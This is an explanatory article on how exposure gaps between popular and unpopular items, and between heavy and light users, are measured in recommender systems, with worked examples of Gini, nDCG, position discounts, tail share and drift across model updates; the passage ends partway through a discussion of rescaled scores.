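# Exposure gaps between popular and unpopular items, and between heavy and light users, in recommender systems over time

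## What is exposure in a recommender system, and who competes for it?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person. Streaming services use one to fill the home screen, shops to suggest products, and social networks to order a feed. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) traces the modern form to the early 1990s. Tapestry, an email filter that Xerox PARC built in 1992, used other people's opinions to sort a person's mail. GroupLens automated the idea for news in 1994 by finding readers with similar tastes and suggesting what they had rated highly.

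An item's exposure is its chance of being seen in such lists. A song near the top of many people's lists gets a lot of exposure, but if the system never lists a song, its maker has to rely on search, advertising or word of mouth. Exposure tends to go to items that are already popular, and the item gap is the difference between what popular and unpopular items receive. People with a long recorded history (heavy users) also often get better recommendations than people with a short one (light users), and this difference is the user gap. Both gaps arise from the way a recommender turns past behaviour into a list.

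### From a log to a list

A recommender system works from a record of which users interacted with which items, which can be pictured as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In some systems the cells hold explicit ratings, such as one to five stars. More often now they hold implicit feedback, with a 1 where the user clicked, bought or played the item and nothing elsewhere. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) cautions that a user may not have liked an item marked 1, and that a cell may be empty only because the user never came across the item. The table therefore does not distinguish items that nobody wants from items that nobody has seen.

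Most of the table is empty, and the system's task is to estimate what belongs in the gaps. Matrix factorisation, which became the preferred method in the mid-2000s, does this by giving each user *u* a short vector of numbers, *p_u*, and each item *i* another vector of the same length, *q_i*. The score of an item for a user is the dot product of the two:

f(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each. A user with the vector (2, 0.5) gives a film with the vector (1.5, 0.2) a score of 3.1, and a film with the vector (0.3, 1.8) a score of 1.5, so the first film ranks higher. Nobody decides in advance what the two dimensions stand for, and they often have no obvious meaning. Training finds the numbers by minimising the error on the cells that do have entries:

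Σ (r(u, i) − p_u · q_i)² + λ(‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

Here r(u, i) is the recorded rating or click. The second term penalises large values, with a strength λ that the engineers choose, to keep the model from memorising the log. An algorithm adjusts the vectors a little at a time until the total stops falling. The system then scores every item the user has not tried, sorts them by score and shows the top few.

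The formula already favours items and users with a lot of data. A film with 2,000 ratings contributes 2,000 error terms to the sum, while a film with three ratings contributes only three. With so few terms, the penalty keeps the second film's vector, and therefore its scores, close to zero. Many implementations also fill a sample of the empty cells with an assumed value. If that value is zero, the scores of rarely clicked items fall further. The same applies to a user with three ratings, whose vector captures little of that person's taste.

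Commercial systems often use neural networks, add information about the items themselves and apply business rules to the finished ranking, but they follow the same sequence of logging, training, scoring and listing.

### Short lists and the position discount

A phone screen shows a handful of items, and people pay most attention to the first. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ten million live recommendations of related articles, shuffling randomly chosen lists to separate the effect of position from that of article quality. In the digital library Sowiport, users clicked the top recommendation 0.189% of the time, 53% more than the 0.123% expected if position made no difference. In the reference manager JabRef, they clicked it 1.276% of the time, 87% more than the expected 0.683%.

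To allow for this, researchers weight each position by a discount. The usual one is 1/log2(rank + 1), which gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. An item's exposure is the sum of its weights over all the lists it appears in. A film ranked first on ten lists has an exposure of 10, while one ranked tenth on ten lists has an exposure of about 2.9.

The logarithmic discount is a convention and fits some interfaces badly. Jeunen (2023), in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*, compared it with a million sessions from a social media feed in which the platform had deliberately varied the ranks. The discount fell too slowly, so it overestimated how many views low positions got. A curve that Jeunen derived from how far people scroll fitted the data better and better predicted how a change in the ranking would perform live.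 One special case of that curve is 1/rank, which earlier work on a shopping site had also found to be close to real behaviour.

| Position | 1/log2(rank + 1) | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The choice of position discount affects the size of the measured exposure gap. In a list of ten, the first item gets about 22% of the total exposure under the logarithmic discount and about 34% under the 1/rank discount. If popular items tend to sit at the top, the 1/rank discount makes the gap between popular and unpopular items look wider, even though the lists are identical.

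The standard measure of whether users get what they want, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), uses the same discount. It adds up the weights of the positions that hold items the user wanted and divides by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. Hit rate, a cruder measure, is the share of users whose list contains a wanted item at any position. In an offline test, "wanted" items are those from interactions that the researchers hid from the model during training. If a user's one hidden film appears third in a list of ten, the user counts as a hit and has an nDCG of 0.5. Castells and Jannach point out that the hidden interactions in offline tests come from the same uneven log as the training data, so popular items dominate them too. A system that recommends popular items will score well on both measures partly for that reason.

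### Long-tailed data

A few items typically collect a large part of the interactions in the log, and a long tail of others collects very little. The standard example is GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), a set of film ratings from the team's own recommendation website. It contains 1,000,209 ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,706 films, according to *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025). Fewer than 5% of the possible user-film pairs have a rating. The average film has about 270 ratings, but few films are near the average. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues counted 111 films, less than 3% of the catalogue, that together hold more than 20% of the ratings (*User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, 2021).

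They called these 111 films the head. The 2025 paper on privacy instead counts the top 20% of items as popular, which would be about 740 films in the full dataset. A third option is to count the most-rated films that together received 80% of all ratings. A 2012 thesis, *Recommender systems in industrial contexts*, found that these make up more than 31% of the MovieLens catalogue, well over a thousand titles. "Head items" can therefore mean 111 films or ten times as many in the same data, so an item gap has no clear meaning unless the study states its cut-off.

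*Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) shows that in a later and much larger MovieLens release, a few blockbusters and a few "power users" account for a disproportionate number of the 32 million ratings. But MovieLens leaves out the lightest users. Every user in the dataset has at least 20 ratings, as *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* (2019) notes, whereas many users in data from the review site Epinions have rated a single item. MovieLens experiments that compare heavy and light users therefore probably leave out the people a recommender has the least data about.

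The skew in the log partly reflects what people like and partly what an earlier recommender showed them, and the log alone does not separate the two. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied 24,812 people who used the site between 2015 and 2018 and found that nearly half entered all their ratings within a single day. They were mostly rating films the site showed them. New users had to rate 15 films from a pool of mostly well-known titles before they could use the full system, and the site's ranking formula gave popularity a 10% weight. That version of the site is more recent than the 2003 dataset, but any such log has the same problem.

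### Users, creators and the platform

Three parties have a stake in what goes on the list. Users want items that suit them without a long search. Creators (the musicians, filmmakers, sellers and others who supply the items) want exposure because it leads to sales, plays or followers. The platform that runs the system wants revenue and users who come back.

These interests overlap only partly. A well-known film is a safe recommendation for the platform because many people will click on it, and plenty of users are happy with it. But it is a poor choice for a user with different tastes, and it does nothing for the maker of a lesser-known film that would have suited that user better. *Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a shopping site that keeps recommending popular sellers while equally good but less popular ones get very little exposure. Favoring popular items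 can also hurt the platform. Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite an older estimate that 30–40% of Amazon's book sales came from titles that an ordinary bookshop would not have stocked.

Competition among creators is close to zero-sum because the number of places is fixed. If each of the 6,040 MovieLens users gets a list of ten films, there are 60,400 places, an average of about 16 per film. When Abdollahpouri and colleagues trained a version of matrix factorisation on these data, the 111 head films, which had a fifth of the ratings, received more than 74% of the recommendations. In lists of ten, that would average about 400 places for each head film and between four and five for each of the others.

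Users each have their own list, so they compete for influence on the model rather than for places. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, observe that popular items affect training more because they supply more of the data, and that the same holds for users. Heavy users supply most of the error terms in the sum above, so the item vectors fit their tastes first.

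### The update cycle

Chen and colleagues describe recommendation as a feedback loop with three stages: the platform collects data from users, trains a model on the data, and serves the model's recommendations to users, whose reactions become the next batch of data. Each round of refreshing the model is called an update. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *How to Retrain Recommender System?*, companies commonly run one every day or every week. In their formulation, the platform has the new interactions from period *t*, D_t, at the end of that period, along with all the earlier ones. It uses them to produce a new model, W_t, which should be judged by how well it predicts the interactions of the following period, D_(t+1).

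Platforms update a recommender model in two basic ways. Full retraining uses all the data, old and new. It is the most faithful method but also the slowest, and it needs more computation as the log grows. Fine-tuning starts from the existing vectors and trains them only on the new interactions. It is quick and needs little memory, but the new data can overwrite what the model had learned about people's long-standing tastes, a problem known as forgetting. Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, single out returning users and long-tail items as cases where forgetting is especially damaging. Some platforms compromise by training on the new interactions plus a sample of old ones.

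A gap measured after one update may therefore be a poor guide to the gap a year later. By then the platform will have replaced the model many times, new users and items will have arrived, and tastes will have changed. Much of the log will record reactions to lists produced by earlier versions of the model, which may widen the gap. To account for these changes, Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, recalculate the gap in every period as the recommendation quality for the better-served group minus the quality for the other group on that period's test data. In their experiments, repeated fine-tuning kept overall quality up, while the gap between the groups persisted or grew. They group users by an attribute such as gender rather than by activity, so their results show that gaps can change between updates, but not whether the gap between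 heavy and light users widens or narrows.

A gap's drift is its change from one update to the next. To measure drift, researchers also have to decide whether to keep the groups fixed. A film that was in the tail in January may be a hit by June. If researchers sort the films again at every update, that film leaves the tail and its new exposure no longer counts toward the tail's share, so the item gap can stay wide. If they keep the January groups, the film's new exposure narrows the gap.

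## How is the gap between popular and unpopular items measured?

Researchers measure the gap against different standards of fair exposure. Some compare exposure with an equal split across all items. Others compare it with demand, or check whether popular and unpopular items reach the same share of the people who would like them. The same recommendation lists can look very unequal by one standard and fair by another.

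Suppose a catalogue has two head items, A and B, and eight tail items, C to J. Four users each get a list of three items, with A first, B second and a different tail item (C, D, E or F) third. Nobody sees G, H, I or J. With the logarithmic position discount, A gets an exposure of 4, B gets 2.52, and C, D, E and F get 0.5 each, for a total of 8.52.

### Comparing exposure with an equal split

The most direct measure is the tail's share of all exposure:

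tail share = exposure of tail items / exposure of all items

In the example, the tail's share of position-discounted exposure is 2 / 8.52, or 23%. With the steeper 1/rank discount, it is 18%. Tail items make up 80% of the catalogue, so an equal split would give them 80% of exposure. In *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) leave out the position discount and count how often the system shows each item, which gives the tail 4 of 12 appearances, or 33%.

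The Gini coefficient does not require a line between head and tail. Researchers sort the n items from least to most exposed, write x_j for the exposure of the jth item, and compute

Gini = Σ (2j − n − 1) x_j / (n Σ x_j)

The weight (2j − n − 1) is negative for the less exposed half of the catalogue and positive for the other half, so the Gini rises as exposure shifts toward the most exposed items. The example has a Gini of 57.7 / 85.2, or 0.68. Some papers, including *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026), divide by n − 1 instead of n, which would give 0.75. With thousands of items, the two versions give almost the same value.

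Coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears on at least one list, is 60% here. It ignores how often an item appears, so A counts the same with four appearances as C with one. Mansoury and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that appear at least ten times, which changed the conclusion in one case. They had replaced each star rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, so that four stars counted for less on a book that almost everyone gave five. When they tried this on ratings from the book site Goodreads, with a method that recommends what similar readers liked, more books appeared at least once but fewer appeared at least ten times. The 2,225 users received ten recommendations each, 22,250 in all, so no system could have shown all 3,423 books ten times. A high minimum can penalise a system for spreading exposure widely.

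### Comparing exposure with demand

An equal split takes no account of whether anyone wants the items. Merit-based measures do, by comparing exposure with relevance, which usually means the number of users who would like an item. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), Singh and Joachims proposed that each group's exposure should be in the same proportion to its merit:

average exposure of head / average merit of head = average exposure of tail / average merit of tail

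No single list can be perfectly fair to two equally relevant items, because one of them has to come first. If all four users like A and B equally but every list puts A first, A gets an exposure of 4 and B only 2.52. Equity of attention, as described in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by comparing the attention and the relevance that each item accumulates over time. If the system swaps A and B on two of the four lists, each ends up with an exposure of 3.26.

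Expected exposure applies the same idea to systems that randomise their rankings. Researchers average an item's exposure over all the lists the system might produce, then take the squared difference between this average and a target in which equally relevant items get equal exposure. If item A always comes first and item B second, their exposures are 1 and 0.63. If each comes first half the time, both have an expected exposure of 0.82 per list.

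### Reaching the people who would like the item

Equal opportunity is a looser standard. It does not require head and tail items to have the same exposure, only that a user who would like a tail item is as likely to see it as a user who would like a head item is to see that one. The measure is the true positive rate, calculated separately for head and tail:

true positive rate = user-item pairs where the user wants the item and sees it / all pairs where the user wants the item

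PopREO is the standard deviation of the groups' rates divided by their mean, so it is 0 when the rates are equal. A simulation by Zhu and colleagues, covered later, instead uses the Gini coefficient of true positive rates.

To apply these measures to the ten items, we need to know which users want which items. The table pairs the same lists with three invented sets of preferences.

- **Mostly head:** all four users want A and B, and one user also wants the tail item on her list.
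- **Some tail:** all four want A and B, and each also wants the tail item on their own list.
- **Mostly tail:** two users want A and the other two want B. Each also wants the tail item on their own list and one of the four items that nobody sees.

| Preferences | Tail share of demand | Exposure per interested user: head | Exposure per interested user: tail | True positive rate: head | True positive rate: tail |
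|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly head | 11% | 0.82 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Some tail | 33% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly tail | 67% | 1.63 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |

The tail share is 23% and the Gini is 0.68 in every row, but relative to demand, the tail gets too much exposure in the first row and too little in the other two. The true positive rates differ only in the last row, where PopREO is 0.33. In the middle row, the merit-based gap comes entirely from position. If every place counted equally, head and tail items would each get an exposure of 1 per interested user. The true positive rate doesn't capture this gap because it counts third place the same as first.

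These calculations assume that researchers know what every user wants, but they usually infer it from the log. If the log in the last row came from a system that showed the same lists, it would contain no sign that anyone wanted G, H, I or J. The tail's true positive rate would then appear to be 100% instead of 50%, and PopREO would fall to 0. Merit-based measures and equal opportunity can therefore miss the most neglected items.

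### Cut-offs and list length

The tail share also depends on where the researchers draw the line between head and tail. Suppose the ten items have 40, 25, 10, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 past interactions, in order from A to J. Three common rules give three different answers for the same lists:

| Head items | Head in the example | Tail share of exposure | Tail share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items that hold about 20% of interactions | A | 53% | 90% |
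| Most popular 20% of items | A, B | 23% | 80% |
| Smallest set that holds 80% of interactions | A, B, C, D | 12% | 60% |

Mansoury and colleagues use the rule in the top row. *When Popularity Fails* (Raj, Prateek and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical tail as about 80% of the catalogue with only 20% of the interactions. In MovieLens 1M, one of that paper's two datasets, Mansoury and colleagues report that the top 20% of films hold around 65% of the ratings, which leaves about 35% for the other 80%. A threshold on that dataset can therefore match the 80% figure or the 20% figure, but not both.

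Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 157 papers and found that researchers usually form groups of popular and unpopular items with fixed thresholds or percentiles. They found no paper that tested whether the groups were reliable. Reporting the tail share for several cut-offs would at least show whether a study's conclusion depends on the cut-off.

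List length matters for a similar reason. If the four users saw only the first two places, the tail share would be zero. If the lists had five places and the last two also held tail items, it would be 45%. Popular items cluster at the top of real lists too. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, trained a matrix factorisation model on Last.fm music-listening data and measured exposure in a moving window of five places. The Gini was 0.91–0.92 for places 1 to 5 and 0.87–0.88 for places 5 to 9. Evaluating lists of 20 for an app that displays five will probably understate the gap users encounter.

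### Items or creators

Most measures count items, but one creator may supply many of them, and measuring exposure by creator can give quite a different result. Suppose five creators own two items each. If A and B belong to different creators, each of whom also owns an item that nobody sees, the Gini across creators is 0.42. If one creator owns both A and B, and two others own only unseen items, it is 0.66. The lists and the item-level Gini of 0.68 are the same in both cases.

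Researchers also have to choose between measuring a creator's total exposure and the average per item. Li and colleagues use the average so that a large catalogue does not produce a high score by itself, but a musician with one hit and forty unnoticed songs will then appear badly served.

Their main concern is that a single number can hide both where the inequality lies and which creators it affects. They use the generalised entropy index, a family of inequality measures from welfare economics. If M is the number of creators and s_j is creator j's exposure divided by the average, the index is

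GEI(α) = Σ (s_j^α − 1) / (M α (α − 1))

with separate formulas for α = 0, the average of ln(1/s_j), and α = 1, the average of s_j ln s_j. The evaluator chooses α. Low values give more weight to creators with very little exposure, and high values to those with a great deal. Scores for different values of α are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between systems at the same α.

The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups of creators and inequality within them. When A and B belong to different creators, GEI(2) is 0.32. If we put those two creators in one group and the other three in another, 0.28 comes from the difference between the groups' averages and 0.04 from differences within the groups. Most of the inequality is therefore between popular and unpopular creators. If the between-group part were small, an intervention aimed at the gap between the groups would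 leave most of the inequality.

Li and colleagues tested eight methods for spreading exposure on play records from the gaming platform Steam, Amazon reviews of video games, and beer reviews. They added each method to two standard recommenders and tuned it to keep about 90% of the original accuracy. The best method often depended on the α used in the GEI. Four of the eight methods re-rank lists that a recommender has already produced. Among these four, on the beer data with the LightGCN recommender, one method was best at α = 0 and 0.5, another at α = 1 and a third at α = 2. On the Amazon data, a method called FOCF lowered the Gini from 0.918 to 0.894, indicating more equal exposure, but raised GEI(0) from 9.5 to 13.2, indicating that the least exposed creators were worse off.

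GEI(0) is undefined for a creator with zero exposure, so Li and colleagues add a constant equal to a trillionth of the average exposure. Each creator with zero exposure then adds about 27.6 (the natural logarithm of a trillion) to the sum before averaging, so the score mostly reflects how many such creators there are. A constant of a millionth would halve that contribution. The increase from 9.5 to 13.2 probably means that more creators disappeared from the lists, but its size has little meaning because it depends on the constant.

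Where the inequality came from depended on how they grouped the creators. When they grouped them by catalogue size, most of it lay within groups, especially in the Steam and beer data. When they grouped them by average interactions per item, which is close to a measure of popularity, the between-group part was often much larger, particularly on Steam. However, they merged all creators with fewer than ten items into a single artificial creator, which in the beer data combined 614 breweries that supplied about a fifth of the beers. The results therefore give little information about small creators, who are often the ones fairness measures are meant to protect.

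### Measures that fail or mislead

Rampisela examined eight measures of how equally individual items share exposure, first by analysing the formulas and then by applying them to seven recommenders on six datasets. Rampisela found that several widely used measures fail in ordinary conditions. The study does not cover comparisons between head and tail groups.

Entropy is highest when all items appear equally often. Computing it requires the logarithm of each item's share of appearances, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so entropy has no value if any item never appears. Four items in our example never appear. In Rampisela's experiments, the original formula failed for every recommender on every dataset. Summing only over the items that appear solves the problem.

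Another measure counts an item as satisfied if it appears at least as often as it would under an equal split, rounded down to a whole number. If there are fewer places than items, the equal split rounds down to zero, so every item counts as satisfied. If the example's lists had only two places each, there would be eight places for ten items. Only A and B would appear, yet the score would be perfect. Rampisela advises against using the measure when there are fewer places than items.

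The Gini coefficient has a less obvious problem. In theory it runs from 0 to 1, but a system with a limited number of places cannot reach either end. Rampisela worked out the real limits for the version without a position discount. If k is the list length, m the number of users and n the number of items, the worst case is k identical items on everybody's list, which gives

highest Gini = 1 − k/n

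The best case spreads the km places as evenly as possible. If r is the remainder when km is divided by n, then

lowest Gini = r(n − r) / (kmn)

In the example, the Gini without a discount is 0.60, which is 82% of the way from the best possible result (0.13) to the worst (0.70). This is worse than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Rampisela recommends rescaling the measure so that 0 and 1 correspond to the real limits. Rescaling makes little difference for a large catalogue. On MovieLens 1M with lists of ten, it changed one model's Gini from 0.893 to 0.895. It matters more in areas such as insurance, where there may be only a few products to recommend.

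Other measures are hard to interpret. One compares each item's exposure for each user with what random lists would give. When the system made only one round of recommendations, this measure had the same value for every recommender on a given dataset. A related measure, which first averages over users, varied between recommenders, but often only in the fourth decimal place or beyond. Rampisela discourages using either measure, along with a third that depends on how the researchers define similar items.

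Even the measures that work can give very different scores to the same lists. For a neural recommender on the Last.fm data, Jain's index, a measure borrowed from computer networks, was 0.13, while coverage was 0.68 and the corrected entropy was 0.76. All three have a maximum of 1, but a coverage of 1 means only that every item appears at least once. Rampisela also built an artificial case in which one item appeared on all 1,000 users' lists and a different item filled each of the remaining 9,000 places. Coverage was 0.9, but Jain's index was still close to 0 because it heavily penalises the one dominant item.

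The measures agreed much better when Rampisela used them to rank recommenders from most to least equal, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 1 on MovieLens 1M. The measures are therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for deciding whether one system is fair. Rampisela recommends using the original versions only to compare systems, and the rescaled versions to judge how far a system is from the best possible result. Some measures that combine exposure and relevance gave nearly perfect fairness scores almost regardless of the recommendation lists, so Rampisela advises measuring exposure and relevance separately.

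### Is equal exposure fair when demand is unequal?

All the equal-split measures treat an even distribution as the ideal, and many researchers dispute that. Deldjoo and colleagues argue that a system can give popular items more than their share of exposure without being unfair in an ethical or legal sense. Whether it is unfair depends on what the platform owes to whom, which most of the papers they reviewed did not specify. There is a public debate about discrimination in job recommendation, but they saw no evidence of a similar debate about whether a film service should recommend more niche films.

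More equal exposure can also leave many users less satisfied. Rampisela gives the example of a service that recommends niche films to a general audience. Xia and colleagues similarly object to methods that put tail items directly into people's lists, arguing that the mismatch with users' tastes drives them away. Their own method gradually moves users' preferences toward tail items, and in simulations it kept users engaged for longer than competing methods did. But it avoids the conflict by changing what people want, and it is not obvious that a platform is entitled to do that to promote unpopular items.

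Raj and colleagues defend more equal exposure by pointing out that minority creators and niche communities often end up in the tail, so low exposure for the tail harms them disproportionately. This is a good reason to measure those creators' exposure directly, but low popularity is a crude way to identify them. The tail also contains unsuccessful products from large companies, and a system could raise the tail's share of exposure by promoting those.

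A platform's click log reflects earlier exposure as well as demand. A platform that allocates exposure in proportion to past clicks will therefore tend to preserve its earlier choices, even if new users would have liked other items just as much. This undermines merit-based measures more than equal-split measures, which do not need an estimate of demand.

Some evidence also suggests that part of the gap does not reflect demand. When Mansoury and colleagues converted ratings to percentiles, four of the six recommenders they tested on Goodreads became more accurate and distributed exposure more equally. Accuracy fell in other cases. On MovieLens, for example, the method based on similar users lost 7.6% of its nDCG while its coverage rose by 48%. Popular items also dominate the test data, so the true loss to users may be smaller, but an offline test cannot show by how much.

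The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers can estimate demand independently of what the system has shown. Without such an estimate, the tail share and the Gini are best read as measures of concentration. High concentration is a reason to look for unfair treatment, but it does not establish it. Li and colleagues make the assumption about what exposure is fair explicit by setting a target exposure for each creator and measuring inequality in the ratio of actual to target exposure. People who disagree about fairness can then see that they disagree about the targets.

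### Following the gap from one update to the next

All these choices matter more when researchers track the gap over time. Suppose G and H have become hits by the next update. The system now puts them at the top of every list in place of A and B, and C, D, E and F stay in third place.

| Measure | Update 1 | Update 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail share, groups fixed at update 1 | 23% | 100% | 62% |
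| Tail share, groups re-drawn at each update | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Gini | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

As with the film that became a hit between January and June, the result depends on whether the groups are fixed or re-drawn. The gap has reversed with fixed groups and is unchanged with re-drawn ones. Fixed groups are better for finding out whether items that started out unpopular get more exposure later. Re-drawn groups show whether the system still concentrates exposure on whatever is popular at the time. A study can report both, along with the number of items that changed group. In this case, two of the eight tail items moved up and both head items moved down.

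Fixed and re-drawn item groups each bias the measured gap. Some items are in the head at the start because of a brief burst of attention. Their popularity will tend to fall whatever the recommender does, so the gap between fixed groups may narrow by itself. Re-drawn groups can make the measurement circular. If researchers sort the items using clicks that the recommendation lists produced, an item can enter the head because the system has just shown it to many people, and the tail share will be low almost by definition. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the groups from data that predate the lists they are measuring.

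Exposure measures also depend on the time window. The Gini in the table is 0.68 at each update but 0.45 over both, because exposure went to different items each time. A creator who can wait may care more about the cumulative figure, and one who needs income this month may care more about the figure for each update. Cumulative measures also change slowly when exposure drifts. If the tail share is 40% for nine updates and then drops to 10%, the average over all ten is still 37%. Rampisela notes that researchers have evaluated repeated recommendations both ways, and that more rounds add places, which gives every item more chances to appear. Cumulative scores are therefore comparable only between windows of the same length.

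The Gini can also rise because the catalogue grows. If ten new items arrive and the system shows none of them, the Gini in the first example rises from 0.68 to 0.84, even though every user sees the same list as before. Researchers can separate out this effect by also calculating the Gini for the original items alone. New items can't be sorted into head or tail because they have no past popularity, so some studies compare them with old items directly.

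## How is the gap between heavy and light users measured?

A "disparity between heavy and light users" can mean three different things, because items receive exposure, not viewers. Heavy users may get better recommendations. Light users may get recommendations that match their taste for popular or niche items less closely. On networks that suggest people to follow, heavy users may also appear on more recommendation lists than light users.

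Researchers usually measure the first as a difference in average quality:

user gap = average quality for heavy users − average quality for light users

Recommendation quality here means nDCG or F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the list that the user wanted) and recall (the share of the wanted items that are in the list). Many papers report only the size of the difference in quality between heavy and light users, so readers can't tell which group is better off.

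The measure of fit to taste is popularity lift. An item's popularity is the number of users who have interacted with it. Let H be the average popularity of the items in a group's histories and R the average popularity of the items the system recommends to the group, with each user counting equally. Then

popularity lift = (R − H) / H

If the films in a user's history have 200 ratings on average and the recommended films have 500, the lift is 1.5. A lift of 0 means that the recommended films are as popular, on average, as those in the user's history. Some papers call this measure ΔGAP and give it as a percentage.

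For connection suggestions, the measure is exposure per member, which is a group's total exposure on other people's lists divided by the group's size. If 10 heavy users receive a total exposure of 50 and 90 light users also receive 50, the heavy users average 5 each and the light users about 0.56. A long-run study of connection recommendations, covered later, uses exposure in this sense. Most other work on heavy and light users is about recommendation quality rather than exposure.

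### The top 5% against everyone else

*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern that most later studies follow. It used Amazon reviews of beauty products, groceries and health products, and labeled the 5% of users with the most interactions advantaged and the other 95% disadvantaged. Only 6.4% of the grocery reviewers had 20 or more interactions in the training data, so a little over 20 reviews was enough to put a user in the top group.

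Li and colleagues found that heavy users got better recommendations than light users from all four models on all three datasets, by 0.18 to 0.32 in nDCG. With NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, heavy users in the grocery dataset scored 0.68 and light users 0.36. The gap depended on how the researchers ranked users. It was 0.32 by number of interactions, 0.27 by total spending, and 0.13 by most expensive purchase.

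The test was easier than real recommendation because the models had to pick out each user's hidden items from a pool with only 100 other random products, whereas the full grocery catalogue has 8,713. The absolute scores are therefore much higher than a live system would get.

The maximum F1 score also depends on how many hidden items a user has. On a list of ten, a user with one hidden item can score at most 0.18, because the other nine places must be misses, while a user with five can reach 0.67. The average user in the beauty data has about nine interactions, and a tenth of the data went into the test set, so most light users probably had a single hidden item. Light users would then have much lower F1 scores even if the model served both groups equally well. nDCG gives better evidence of a real gap because it divides by the best score the user could have had. Recall has the opposite flaw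 to F1, since a user with 100 hidden items cannot score above 0.2 on a list of 20.

Li and colleagues also re-ranked the lists to maximise the models' own scores while keeping the gap below a limit. For NeuMF on the grocery data, this cut the nDCG gap from 0.32 to 0.11 and raised overall nDCG from 0.389 to 0.401. The overall figure rose because light users, who are 95% of the total, went from 0.361 to 0.392. But heavy users fell from 0.683 to 0.500, which accounts for about 86% of the narrowing.

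The size of the gap alone does not show which of these two ways closed it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Intra- and Inter-group Optimal Transport for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* that a model can look fair because it serves both groups badly, and they propose a measure that separates such cases. Reporting each group's score next to the gap would also largely solve this problem.

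### Does the gap appear outside Amazon?

Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, repeated the experiment with six models on eight datasets covering films, music, books, places, shopping and consumer opinions. They say the original method assumed the re-ranking step could use the hidden test answers, and they did not allow this. On average, re-ranking still narrowed the gap by 42% and raised nDCG by 4%.

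On Epinions, a review site, heavy users had 1.9 to 2.7 times the nDCG of light users with all six models. One of them recommended the same ten most popular items to everyone, and it still scored 0.057 for heavy users and 0.029 for light ones. This is probably because heavy users have interacted with more items, so their items hidden for testing more often include one of the ten. The gap was 0.028 for this popular list and 0.044 for NeuMF. A good part of the measured user gap may therefore be unrelated to how well a model captures each person's taste.

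The result for music on Last.fm was mixed, and light users did better with two of the six models. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues attribute this to the relatively high number of interactions per user on Last.fm, but their Epinions users had more (39 compared with 35). The counts they report suggest another explanation, that the "top 5%" on Last.fm were not the users with the most artists. This group averaged 27 artists each in the training data, and everyone else averaged 24. But the fifth of users with the most popular artists in their histories averaged 33, and the top 5% by number of artists could not have averaged less than that. The researchers may have ranked users by something else, such as number of plays. Either way, the Last.fm result is weak evidence about heavy users.

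The gap returned on Last.fm when Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues grouped users by the number of popular artists in their histories. With NeuMF, the users with the most popular artists scored 0.068 and the rest 0.035. They recommend this grouping as more general because, in their view, it does not depend on the length of a user's history. That seems doubtful, since a long history will usually contain more popular items, so counting those items is largely another way of measuring activity. *The Unfairness of Active Users and Popularity Bias in Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (Rahmani, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.93 between the length of a user's history and the number of popular places in it, using data on visits to restaurants, shops and other places.

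### Plain and relative gaps

A gap of 0.04 is 10% of light users' score if they score 0.40, but twice their score if they score 0.02. In *CPFair*, Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022) tested two matrix factorisation models (PF and WMF) and two neural models (NeuMF and VAECF) on the same eight datasets, again counting the top 5% of users as heavy. Their Epinions scores show how much the choice between an absolute and a relative gap matters.

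| Model | Heavy users, nDCG | Light users, nDCG | Difference | Difference divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PF | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| WMF | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.45 |
| NeuMF | 0.084 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| VAECF | 0.080 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.31 |

WMF has the smallest gap of the four in absolute terms and the largest in relative terms. Naghiaei and colleagues define their measure as the plain difference, but their reported values match the last column, so they need to be converted before they are compared with figures from other studies.

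Their charts are harder to interpret, because they rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

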